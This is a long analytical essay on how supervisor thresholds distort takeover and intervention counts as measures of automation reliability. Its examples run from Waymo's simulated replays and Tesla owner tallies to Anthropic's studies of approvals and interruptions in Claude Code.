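In this test, the choice of what to count affects the rate more than the driver's caution does. Counting only critical failures divides the rate by between 2.3 and 10, while removing the false positives divides it by 1.25.

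The precautionary class is the hardest to judge. The van would probably have recovered, so the takeover was unneeded if only the outcome matters, but the takeover also exposed real misbehaviour that a developer would want to fix. A regulator estimating crash risk might leave these cases out, while an engineer looking for faults should keep them.

The 20% share of false positives is rough because it rests on only 30 events. If the takeovers were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 10% to 37%. The share is also likely to be higher for better systems, which have fewer real faults. The van had a genuine problem about every 10 km, so even a nervous driver usually had good reason to take over.

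An earlier study of everyday driving, described in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), provides some support for this. Most driver-initiated takeovers in the study were voluntary adjustments unrelated to traffic, and drivers who made more of them were less satisfied with the system. Such takeovers are poor evidence of danger, but they are some evidence of what drivers dislike.

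### How Google and Waymo simulated takeovers

An annotator can read 30 logs closely, but a large fleet produces far too many takeovers for that. Google instead replayed takeovers in simulation, and 13 of the 69 safety takeovers in its 2015 report to the DMV ended in a simulated contact. Robohub's *Google's detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016) quotes Chris Urmson, who led engineering on the project, as saying that two of the 13 contacts were with traffic cones and that another driver's recklessness caused three.

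Eight of the simulated contacts came in about 53,000 miles in late 2014, and five in about 370,000 miles in 2015. The rate fell from one per 6,600 miles to one per 74,000, a drop too large to attribute to chance even with so few events. But the rate of safety takeovers was rising, according to Robohub, with 29 of the 69 in the last five months. The raw takeover count thus suggested that the car was getting worse at a time when the simulations suggested a large improvement. More cautious drivers or more difficult streets could explain the difference.

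Waymo (2016) describes a similar process for the following year, in which the simulator could also create thousands of variations on a takeover by changing the timing, speeds and angles. It gives no count of simulated contacts, however. The fullest public account came four years later, when Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a supervisor on board. They also included 65,000 driverless miles. Their simulation has four steps:

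1. Engineers load the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover into a simulator, along with the recorded sensor data. The simulator runs the car's software and calculates where the car would have gone in the next few seconds.
2. They check whether the simulated car would ever have occupied the same space as another road user, assuming that everyone else moved exactly as recorded. If not, they count no contact.
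3. If the positions overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have reacted to the simulated car.
4. If the two still collide, they estimate how severe the collision would be from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The third step is necessary because the recorded traffic was reacting to the human driver. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that slows for a pedestrian standing near a crossing. The supervisor sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the car continues to slow down and the recorded vehicle behind runs into it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

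Waymo replayed each takeover with the software version that was driving at the time. Newer software would have given misleading results, because its developers had already learned from those takeovers.

The simulations produced contact after 27 takeovers, about one for every 226,000 miles. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact, so there must have been over 27,000 of them, or at least one every 226 miles. Most were probably routine, since the paper counts every exit from autonomous mode, whatever the reason.

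### Adding real and simulated contacts

Schwall and colleagues also counted 20 real contacts, for a total of 47. Two of the real contacts happened after a takeover and would have been worse without it, so the paper lists them under their simulated outcomes, giving 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

The total of real and simulated contacts depends much less on the supervisor's tolerance threshold than a disengagement rate does. A fault that would have caused a collision appears as a simulated contact if the supervisor catches it and as a real one if the supervisor misses it. A more tolerant supervisor will have more real contacts and fewer simulated ones, but the total stays about the same as long as the simulation is accurate.

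Counting only real crashes would also distort the picture of which kinds of collision the car is prone to. Of the 15 angled collisions, which typically involve crossing or turning vehicles, 14 happened only in simulation, compared with 2 of the 16 rear-end collisions. A supervisor can often brake for a car that cuts across, but can do little about being hit from behind while waiting at a light. Without a supervisor, a much larger share of the same cars' crashes would have been angled collisions, including some of the most severe in the data.

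### Assumptions about other road users

Waymo's reaction models assume that people respond after a delay when events violate their expectations, and that they can brake or swerve only so hard. The company calibrated them on real collisions and near-collisions, with separate models for road users such as lorry drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such models matter. The researchers selected 2,636 scenarios in which a car's new path would conflict with recorded traffic, and replayed the other vehicles exactly as logged. The car collided with at least one of them in 83% of scenarios, although the researchers had chosen conflicts that reasonable drivers could avoid.

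For its published results, Waymo used models that give a single response to each situation, which can hide risk. Suppose that in each of 100 takeovers the driver behind would have had to brake within 1.5 seconds to avoid contact, and that 90% of drivers would manage it. A model with a typical response time would predict no contacts, while one that includes slow drivers would give each case a 10% chance of contact and predict about ten. Schwall and colleagues suggest using such probabilities as a possible improvement, and Waymo reports using both kinds of model in a companion paper on its safety methods (Waymo, 2020).

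Learned simulators generate possible futures from a recorded scene, so a verdict based on a single run can depend on chance. *BirdDreams* (2026) ran a simulation twice with the same starting image, road and car path, changing only the random seed. One run ended in a collision and the other did not.

Another problem is that Waymo's engineers apply a reaction model only after finding that the recorded positions overlap, so the model can only remove contacts. Suppose a supervisor brakes hard and a cyclist, hearing the tyres, stops. In the replay, the cyclist still stops and the simulated car drives past without contact. Without the braking, the cyclist might have ridden into the car's path. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations can err in both directions, but in cases like this one the error always makes the car look safer.

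Some assumptions in a replay are about a particular driver. In one case, a vehicle was driving towards Waymo's car on the wrong side of the road at night. In the simulation, Waymo's car stopped and the other vehicle hit it at 29 miles per hour. The engineers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. That is plausible, but an alert driver might have swerved and avoided the collision.

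A simulator's training data can also bias it towards safe outcomes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested three learned simulators on scenes from half a second before a real accident and on similar scenes with no accident.

| Simulator | Collisions predicted before accidents | Collisions predicted in safe scenes | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
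| NWM | 86% | 8% | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Vista | 9% | 2% | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages using the signal detection formulas, with c measured from the midpoint. GEM and Vista are worse than NWM at telling dangerous scenes from safe ones, and they have a much higher threshold for predicting a collision. An analyst who used either to review takeovers would classify most of the necessary takeovers as unneeded. Replay therefore replaces the supervisor's threshold with the simulator's, which is at least the same for every takeover.

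### Missed faults

Even a perfect simulator can only replay interventions, so it can't find faults that the supervisor let pass. In the worked example of Agents A and B, a perfect replay would remove every unneeded intervention. Agent A, with the cautious supervisor, would drop from 321 interventions to 19, and Agent B, with the tolerant one, from 42 to 20. B would no longer look far better than A, but the two would look about equally good, even though B has twice as many faults.

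Adding real contacts, as Waymo did, recovers the misses that end in a collision, but not those where the car runs a red light at an empty junction or passes a cyclist too closely. Such errors are much more common than collisions and could give early warning of them.

Missed errors can also inflate a success rate. Seegert and colleagues report that the van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights without a disengagement, and they call this a success rate of 98.7%. If the van had run a red light without the driver noticing, the light would have counted as a success. That is unlikely with an attentive driver, but the figure depends on the driver noticing every such error.

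Engineers can search all the recordings, including those without a takeover, for faults that supervisors missed. Waymo does something related when it runs new software on entire past drives. An automated search can flag hard braking or a small gap, but it will overlook faults that leave no such trace. Planting known faults is a more direct test of what supervisors miss.

### Who decides what was needed

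The expert who labelled the Munich takeovers has a threshold too. One annotator might call slightly late braking safe, while another might call it misbehaviour that the van would have recovered from. If a stricter annotator moved three of the six false positives to the precautionary class, the rate without false positives would rise from 0.102 to 0.114 per km. If a more lenient one added three to the false positives, the rate would fall to 0.089. Seegert and colleagues accept that their classes are subjective.

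Reviewers disagree even about simpler questions than whether a takeover was needed. Wang and Zhou had 325 of their clips relabelled by reviewers who did not know the original labels. These reviewers only had to identify the kind of manoeuvre or road situation in each clip, such as a turn or a lane change. The two sets of labels agreed in 79.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judging whether a takeover was needed is harder because it depends on what would have happened without the takeover.

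Developers also have an interest in what these replays show. Waymo designed the car, employed the supervisors, built the simulator and wrote the proprietary reaction models. Outsiders can read its descriptions of the most serious contacts, but they can't rerun the simulations or check the thousands of takeovers it judged harmless. A small change in an assumed response time could remove several contacts from the results, even if everyone acted honestly.

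In *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, Templeton proposed his own classes of takeover. He would separate dangerous acts that lead to contact in simulation from those that only break a traffic rule, and add classes for excessive caution and for takeovers where the simulation did not confirm the driver's concern. He warned that without audits it would be hard to ensure that all companies measured the same way. An auditor could replay a random sample of the takeovers that a company had classed as unneeded, using different reaction models. This would take much less work than repeating the whole analysis, and would show how far the published count depends on the company's assumptions.

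### Debriefs, time-to-collision and confidence displays

Seegert and colleagues suggest, among other improvements to their method, asking drivers for a structured account after each ride or recording a short comment at the moment of the takeover. A driver might have seen something the sensors would not register, such as a pedestrian looking up from a phone. Comments could also help separate sensitivity from caution, because a driver who misread the scene gives a different account from one who read it correctly and preferred not to wait. But people tend to justify what they did, so the driver should comment before seeing the replay, and the annotator should make a first judgement before hearing the comment.

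The researchers also propose adding physical measures such as time-to-collision and post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. Studies typically treat values below one second as a near miss. These measures are consistent, but they are biased against early takeovers. If the van is travelling at 10 metres per second and loses track of a bus 40 metres ahead, the time-to-collision is four seconds. A driver who brakes at once keeps it well above one second, so the measure would class a necessary takeover as unnecessary.

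The same problem affects data from ordinary drivers. Among 3,662 takeovers with usable measurements, Wang and Zhou found 142 in which the time-to-collision fell below two seconds in the five seconds after the system switched off. Some of the other 96% may also have been needed, because the drivers' own braking kept many of the gaps open. Calculating time-to-collision along the simulated path, instead of the path the human drove, would remove the effect of that braking but would again depend on the simulator.

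*DRARL* (2025) proposes automatically sorting takeovers for developers who use them as training data. The method looks for a reason for each disengagement, such as the behaviour of a nearby vehicle, and is meant to keep "casual" disengagements, which have no such reason, from triggering unnecessary training. Sorting errors have a different consequence here, because the software never learns from a real fault if the takeover is wrongly discarded.

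Seegert and colleagues would also like the van to show drivers how confident it is, so that they intervene less often without cause. This could have prevented some of the five takeovers near objects that the van had already detected. But if the van loses track of a bus, it may show high confidence that the road is clear, and a driver who trusts the display would then act later. The display would help only if the van's confidence were lower just before it made a mistake. The team could check this against the eight tracking failures they recorded.

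## Drivers who supervise the same automation differently

A replay can suggest whether a takeover was needed, but not whether another driver would have taken over. Finding that out requires several people to supervise the same automation in the same situations, which is easiest to arrange in a driving simulator.

### Reliable drives followed by a failure

In a simulator experiment in Madison, Wisconsin, 24 people each supervised six automated drives along a suburban street. The car drove in a conservative, moderate or aggressive style and stopped correctly at every stop sign. Drivers pressed the brake if they felt the car was going too fast and the accelerator if they felt it was going too slow, but the pedals had no effect on the car. The researchers treated more time spent pressing the pedals as a sign of less trust.

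On a final drive, the car failed to stop at a stop sign. The researchers timed each driver's braking from a point 963 feet before the stop line, where the conservative style would have begun to slow down. They counted anyone who braked only after the line as late. They excluded one driver who noticed the error but did not press the brake within the intersection.

The response times of the other 23 drivers clustered around two values, so a single regression line would have described them badly. The researchers used a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from two groups, each with its own line, without specifying in advance which drivers belong to which group. The program assigns drivers to groups at random, fits a line to each group, moves drivers to the group whose line fits their data better, and repeats this until the groups stop changing.

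| | Mostly late group | Early group |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 8 | 15 |
| Braked before the stop line | 3 | 15 |
| Predicted response time of a driver who had never pressed the brake | 18.6 seconds | 10.2 seconds |
| Correlation between earlier braking and response time | −0.96 | 0.00 |

In the mostly late group, the drivers who had pressed the brake least during the reliable drives were the slowest to brake when the car failed. In the early group, the amount of braking during the reliable drives made no difference to response time. In a separate model, time on the accelerator did not predict response time in either group, which makes sense if drivers pressed it more from impatience than from worry.

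The correlation of −0.96 overstates the relationship. The program sorts drivers partly by how close they lie to a line, so the eight drivers it grouped together will tend to lie close to one. The groups also overlapped, since 15 of the 23 drivers had some probability of belonging to the mostly late group. A simpler comparison of questionnaire answers avoids the sorting problem. Late responders gave the reliable automation an average trust rating of 2.42, against 1.68 for early responders (95% interval for the difference, 0.16 to 1.31). But only five drivers were late, and the researchers dropped an outlier from the early group.

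The instructions may also have encouraged people to wait, because they described the car as fully self-driving and able to stop at intersections. And a driver who had seen the car brake late in the aggressive style could not know at 963 feet that anything was wrong.

If the link holds up in larger samples, the people who intervene least on good automation may include those who are slowest to catch a failure. The tolerant supervisor in the earlier worked example similarly intervened rarely and missed half the faults. The records with the fewest interventions may therefore be the weakest evidence that the automation is reliable.

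In the early group, drivers who had rarely pressed the brake responded as quickly as those who had pressed it often, so a low count of brake presses alone can't identify the drivers who would miss a failure.

### How trust moves the threshold

A driver's tolerance threshold also changes with experience. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, showed 100 online participants videos of an automated car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle in its lane or an oncoming truck in the next lane. Participants imagined sitting in the driver's seat and decided whether to take over. They then watched either the automation or a person drive the car, depending on their choice, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Each participant did this nine times.

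The researchers fitted two models to the choices. Both assume that a driver weighs the benefit of the car succeeding against the harm of it failing, according to how likely each seems. One model fixes the driver's confidence in the car for each type of incident, while the other lets it rise and fall with trust.

For a pedestrian, the researchers set the value of success at 3 and of failure at −9. A driver who is 90% confident in the car expects a value of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, which the model converts into a 14% chance of taking over. At 70% confidence, the expected value falls to −0.6 and the chance of taking over rises to 65%. For the truck, where the values are 1 and 0, the same loss of confidence raises the chance only from 29% to 33%. The researchers chose these values themselves, but the example shows that a modest change in trust could greatly alter the number of interventions when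 the stakes are high.

The model with trust predicted the choices better. Its log-likelihood was −359, against −447 for the model without trust, where closer to zero means a better fit. Over 900 choices, this means the typical probability given to the observed choice rose from about 61% to 67%, so trust helps but leaves much unexplained. Sheng and colleagues compared the models on the same data they had used to fit them. The takeovers were also imaginary, so participants watching videos at home risked nothing by leaving the car in control.

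The experiment also suggests how differences between drivers could grow. Participants' trust tended to rise after they left the car in control and to stay level or fall after they took over. The car handled every incident safely in the videos, but only participants who did not take over saw it do so. An intervention prevents both the supervisor and the analyst from seeing what the automation would have done. A small initial difference in trust between two drivers could therefore widen, as one repeatedly sees the car succeed and the other keeps taking over before it can.

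In a follow-up, 22 people drove one of two routes in a simulator. Both routes contained the same three types of incident, but one began with the truck and ended with the pedestrian, and the other reversed the order. Participants took over more often on the route that began with the pedestrian, and their trust dropped sharply at the start. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 11 people drove each route, but the result suggests that a test route with a difficult scene near the beginning could produce more interventions than the same route driven in reverse.

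In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had people complete three simulated drives in a car that allowed them to do other things until they were needed. When the driving was riskier, people trusted the car less, watched it more closely and took over more often. Their trust dropped immediately after the automation failed but later recovered completely. A count of interventions taken just after a failure may therefore include more unneeded ones than a count taken a few weeks later, even with the same driver and software.

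In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) followed 45 people through five 25-minute simulated city drives, one or two days apart. The system worked reliably throughout for some participants, while for others it sometimes reached a limit, warned the driver and switched off four seconds later. These handovers limited drivers' trust in the system, kept them monitoring it and improved their interventions.

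Both groups eventually faced a failure in which the system gave no warning and still appeared active. Nkusi and colleagues describe the responses as "alarming", although the car had a camera-based monitor that warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds. Slow responses may therefore depend partly on the automation's own record, and not only on the driver. People who approve a coding agent's commands may similarly become less attentive over a long series of prompts.

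### Takeovers without a fault

Trust is only one reason drivers differ. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) analysed interviews with 103 Tesla owners. All used Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and most also used a test version of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD). Many described serious faults, such as the car running red lights or steering towards other cars. But owners also took over for reasons that had little to do with the car's competence.

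Some drivers disengaged the software because they were in a hurry and found it too careful. Others wanted to enjoy a mountain road, or had a passenger who disliked the jerky driving. Several worried about what people outside the car would think. One turned the system off near a woman with a dog because they expected it to avoid hitting them but make an embarrassing turn. Another said most of their disengagements were meant to spare other drivers' feelings.

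Discomfort is harder to classify because it may be a response to real danger. One driver, unsure how the car would turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic, was "just not willing to find out". Another expected the car to stop behind slowing traffic but braked first about 80% of the time, because the car stopped later than a person would. Nordhoff and De Winter note that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows what the car would have done.

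Impatience can make safer behaviour look worse. Under pressure from the US road-safety regulator, Tesla stopped its software from rolling slowly through stop signs. Some users found the full stops frustrating, and one used the software less because of them. Others regularly pressed the accelerator or took over when the car hesitated at a junction. Counting these takeovers as failures would penalise the car for being cautious.

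Drivers also avoided using the automation when they expected trouble. One always switched Autopilot off before a bend where the map was wrong and back on afterwards. Another tested each software update on the same stretches of road and, if it repeatedly did something very bad on one of them, stopped using the software until the next update. Some turned FSD off when they were tired. These choices remove difficult miles from the record, so the software can appear to improve as its users learn when and where not to use it.

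The interviews can't show how common each reason is. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited people through online Tesla communities, and 91% of them were men. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) gives some figures for a simpler system, a Porsche cruise control that adjusts the car's speed to limits, bends and the vehicle ahead. Seventeen people used it on their commutes for a week and recorded a spoken reason each time they intervened, which included changing the set speed. They intervened 3,335 times in 93 hours, or once every 1.7 minutes.

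With each driver given equal weight, 53.7% of the interventions reflected a personal preference, such as driving slightly above the speed limit. Another 27.7% dealt with traffic situations the system was not designed to handle, such as red lights. Only 12.3% corrected wrong information from the sensors or the map. In the Munich field test, by comparison, a fifth of the takeovers were unneeded, but that count covered only unplanned takeovers by a safety driver.

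The commuters' habits differed widely. Six of the 17 made more than 80% of the interventions to delay slowing before a lower speed limit. If all 17 had intervened equally often, six drivers would have made about 35%. Only three used the control lever to set a speed below the limit. Schwager and colleagues caution that people drove different routes, so some had more opportunities than others to make a particular kind of intervention.

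*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, a later simulator study of the same type of system, removed that problem by giving all 43 participants the same road. It included only situations the system was designed to handle, but participants were still overriding it, or had changed its set speed, for 55% of the driving time. This fell to 23% when the software adapted its speed to each driver's earlier interventions.

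The improvement came from matching people's preferences; the system did not get better at avoiding crashes. Part of the improvement may also reflect practice, because everyone used the standard version first. The counting rules contributed too, since a speed setting that the adaptive version remembered no longer counted as an intervention. The software also learned from accidental presses, and the affected drivers found the resulting behaviour hard to undo.

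### Where drivers behave alike

Differences between drivers seem to matter less once they have decided to brake. Wang and Zhou examined 822 real-road takeovers in which the driver went on following the same vehicle for at least five seconds. They fitted one braking formula to some drivers and used it to predict how others would behave. In the formula, braking is proportional to looming and stronger at higher speeds and shorter gaps. When given the actual movement of the vehicle ahead, the formula predicted the gap over five seconds with a typical error of only 1.34 metres.

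This is evidence that drivers brake in a similar way, but it doesn't show that they decide to take over at the same moment. The researchers don't claim that every driver follows the same rule. The link they found between excess looming and takeovers also held in comparisons within a single drive, so the traffic situation still matters when the driver stays the same.

Urgency may narrow the differences further. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used a questionnaire with 315 people to measure how much they valued safety and saved time in different driving decisions. Two simulator experiments, each with 54 participants, then tested how people responded to a car's suggestions. When participants had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices came close to those that would maximise the values measured in the questionnaire. With less time, they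 tended to make the same simple, cautious choice, such as avoiding a possible collision, whatever the car suggested.

These average tendencies don't measure how much individuals differ, but they suggest that personal thresholds distort the record most in slow, ambiguous situations, such as when a car hesitates at a junction. Takeovers in sudden emergencies may be easier to compare between drivers, though they are much rarer.

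### Tallies kept by Tesla owners

All of these differences affect the FSD Community Tracker, a public tally of problems that Tesla owners report with Full Self-Driving. Drivers record problems on the car's touchscreen during a trip and upload them later, with weekly recognition for the top contributors (Fortune, 2025). According to Electrek, Tesla CEO Elon Musk has twice shared the tally approvingly.

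The FSD Community Tracker separates "critical" disengagements, such as those that avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light, from non-critical ones, such as those made out of courtesy to other drivers. A light tap on the accelerator to hurry the car along counts as an intervention but not a disengagement. These categories should keep many of the takeovers described in the Tesla interviews out of the critical count. But the driver also decides whether the car was about to do something unsafe, so a nervous driver can raise the count both by acting early and by classing more takeovers as critical.

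In 2025, Electrek reported that version 13.2.9 of the software averaged 342 miles per critical disengagement over 40,000 miles, which implies about 117 such disengagements. Other releases of version 13.2 had averaged more than 500 miles, and Electrek concluded that the software had become worse.

A change in who was reporting could produce a similar drop. Suppose that tolerant owners log one critical disengagement per 1,000 miles and cautious owners one per 200, with the same software on the same roads. If cautious owners drive 20% of the miles, the average is 556 miles per critical disengagement. If their share rises to 50%, the average falls to 333. The reported averages don't rule out this explanation, though the software may have become worse.

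In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a post on a personal blog, Roth extracted records for 387 individual contributors and tested a related explanation for a later fall, that inexperienced drivers had caused it. Including people who had driven less than 50 miles changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point. That is some evidence against a large effect of inexperience. But if only 2% of drives contain a critical disengagement, half a point is a quarter of those drives. The test also separated drivers by experience, not by how much they tolerate before stepping in.

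Roth also compared contributors with themselves across two major versions, which removes stable differences between drivers. Only 17 people had usable data, because the method required at least one critical disengagement on each version, and 76% of the individual records for version 14 had none. The comparison therefore leaves out the people who recorded the fewest critical disengagements, who may have had the best drives or the highest thresholds for stepping in.

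### Measuring each driver's threshold

A company that employs its test drivers could measure their thresholds directly with a design like the Wisconsin experiment. Each driver would watch the same simulated drives, all known to be harmless, and press a pedal if they wanted to step in, though the pedal would not affect the car. The share of drives in which a driver pressed it would give that driver's threshold in the signal detection model, with 31% corresponding to 0.5 and 2.3% to 2.

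This would supply one of the three unknowns behind an intervention count. Estimating the driver's sensitivity would also require drives with known faults. Each driver would need to face more than the single failure in Wisconsin, because one hit or miss is too little to estimate an individual's hit rate. The company would have to repeat the measurement, because trust and monitoring can change within a few drives. Drivers might press more readily in a test than on the road, where an unneeded takeover interrupts the trip and may annoy the people behind.

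## Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

A driver who distrusts a car's automation can do little except take over, but a programmer supervising a coding agent has more options, and the choice among them affects what the log contains. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer under the user's supervision.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, by default, Claude Code asks for approval before every file write and every command, so the user can reject a bad edit before it is made. But this means nobody can start a large task and walk away, so some users turn off the permission checks and let the agent act without asking. Auto mode is a compromise in which a classifier checks each action for signs of danger, such as the mass deletion of files, before it runs. In every setting, the user can also interrupt the agent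 while it works. For example, a user who asked it to find out why a web shop charges some customers twice might point out that it is looking at the wrong payment system.

Constant approval prompts can make people careless. Willison, who blogs about software and AI, writes that "confirmation fatigue is real". An experiment with 1,053 people tested their approvals by planting dangerous commands.

Rejecting an edit and interrupting the agent are both interventions. A user who switches to automatic approval will reject fewer actions and probably interrupt more, even if the agent makes the same mistakes.

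### The February 2026 study

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this supervision changes with experience. The researchers analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, and 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. They divided each session into turns. A turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

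The product's own data show how long a turn lasted. The researchers had Claude read the record and classify anything that needed interpretation, such as the difficulty of a task or the reason for an interruption. Privacy constraints kept them from inspecting the underlying user data, so they checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

Those checks exposed at least one bias, which was that Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. When it judged that no human was involved in an action, it was nearly always right. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. By these estimates, humans were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

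The main result concerns two habits that both became more common with experience.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | about 5% | about 9% |

The first row compares users with fewer than 50 sessions to those who had reached 750. Claude Code would seem to become much more reliable as people used it if automatic approval measured its quality, but almost twice as bad if interruptions did.

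Anthropic's simpler explanation is that new users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. The write-up doesn't report how often users rejected actions, so readers can't tell whether the total number of interventions rose or fell.

### Other reasons for the rise

The published figures allow a rough test of whether the switch to automatic approval could explain the whole rise in interruptions. If each mode has a fixed interruption rate, and the table's shares of sessions are also shares of turns, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under automatic approval. A gap that wide is possible, but it suggests that something else contributed.

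Anthropic notes one possible explanation, that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that the default settings push new users towards approvals, so part of the change may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start.

The most experienced users are also unusual. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and was published five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. People who found the agent useless or too tiring to supervise are unlikely to have reached that number. Those who did also used newer versions of the software in their later sessions.

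The trend in interruptions can also depend on whether they are counted per turn or per action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had Claude rate how well each user understood the task. A typical prompt from a novice set off about five actions, compared with twelve for an expert. Understanding a task is not the same as having used the product for a long time, but if new and experienced users differed in the same way, interruptions would fall from 1 per 100 actions for new users to 0.75 for experienced users, even though they rose from 5% to 9% of turns.

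The agent can also lower the interruption rate by stopping itself. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it presented a choice between approaches. If Claude asks which payment system to examine, the user doesn't need to interrupt to correct it. A version that asked more questions could have a lower interruption rate even if it understood the code no better. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the questions are necessary.

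Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible for the turns they interrupted. For the other 91% of turns, the record doesn't show whether the user was watching and satisfied or not watching at all.

### What people interrupt for

Claude examined the session around each of 500,000 sampled interruptions, inferred why the user had stepped in, and grouped similar reasons. The researchers then merged some closely related groups by hand. The five reasons they published cover 68% of interruptions.

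| Reason for interrupting | Share | Was it an error by the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Sometimes |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Sometimes |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% | No |
| The requirements had changed | 5% | No |
| Other reasons | 32% | Unknown |

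The last column is an interpretation of the categories and is not part of Anthropic's data. On this reading, at least 19% of interruptions did not record an error. The other 81% is an upper limit on the share that did, because none of the remaining categories consists solely of errors.

The largest category combines interruptions that correct Claude's mistakes with interruptions that fill in an incomplete request. A user might step in because Claude edited the wrong file, or because they forgot to mention that the shop has two payment systems, though a better agent might have asked about that. A count of errors would have to separate these cases, and reasonable people would disagree about some of them.

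The second category depends heavily on the user's patience. One person stops the agent after thirty seconds of silence, while another keeps waiting. "Excessive" is also ambiguous. When Claude reorganises three files, a user who wanted a one-line fix may be annoyed, but another might be grateful.

Some interruptions reflect well on the agent. Halfway through Claude's investigation, a user may see what is causing the double charges, stop Claude and make the fix alone. A slower or less helpful agent would not have been interrupted at that point.

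Claude's inferences about why users interrupted add further uncertainty. Claude Code users can stop the agent without giving a reason, unlike the commuters who tested Porsche's cruise control, who recorded their reasons aloud. Claude was also classifying complaints about itself, which could bias the results in either direction. Anthropic could check these inferences by asking a random sample of users for their reason immediately after an interruption and comparing their answers with Claude's.

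### Fewer interventions and more success

One set of figures in the study looks like better evidence of improvement. Among Anthropic employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled.

The 39% fall in interventions would be weak evidence by itself, because a modest rise in tolerance could produce it. In the worked example with Agent A, raising the cautious supervisor's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts interventions by 38% and lets about three faults through instead of one.

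The separate success measure makes this explanation much less convincing. More tolerant supervisors would let more faults pass, which should leave success unchanged or reduce it. Success instead doubled, which suggests that something improved. But we can't tell from this measure how much of the fall in interventions came from that improvement. Employees could have become more tolerant while the agent also became better, because two extra missed faults in 1,000 episodes would hardly affect a success rate.

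The improvement may not all have been in the agent, either. Employees had four months to learn which tasks to give it and how to describe them, and the product around the model was changing too. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity and judged which had succeeded, and the tasks it placed in the hardest group may have been different by December. The success figure covers only that group, whereas Anthropic presents the intervention figure as an average per session, without that restriction. The study also doesn't give the starting success rate, and a doubling from 10% to 20% would mean something quite different from a doubling from 40% to 80%.

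Anthropic's later analysis, covering October 2025 to April 2026, used a stricter test called verified success. A session passed only if Claude judged that the user had achieved what they set out to do and the session contained at least one hard sign of success, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or explicit confirmation from the user.

This test is harder to satisfy by leaving the agent alone, but the result still depends on the supervisor. Sessions with users whom Claude rated as novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. These rates compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupational group of user. A company could therefore raise its agent's success rate by recruiting more knowledgeable users.

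The expertise rating also partly measures intervention, because one of the signals Claude looked for was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. Someone who made apt corrections was therefore more likely to count as an expert, which makes it hard to say how much expertise caused the success. Anthropic also suggests that managers' high rate of verified success may partly reflect a greater tendency to confirm when they have got what they asked for.

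The work changed during those seven months. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Comparing intervention rates across this period therefore means comparing different work as well as different software.

Random assignment would remove many of these problems. Anthropic could give a random half of users a new version of the model and the rest the old one, without telling them which they had. Strict and tolerant users, and easy and difficult tasks, would then be split about evenly between the versions. Anthropic would still need to measure success alongside interventions, because users would also interrupt a version less if its mistakes were harder to notice.

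### Google DeepMind's 88%

Other companies publish a different kind of figure, the share of work in which a human took part. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some components of AI research, "but humans remain involved". According to the news site Decrypt, about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute.

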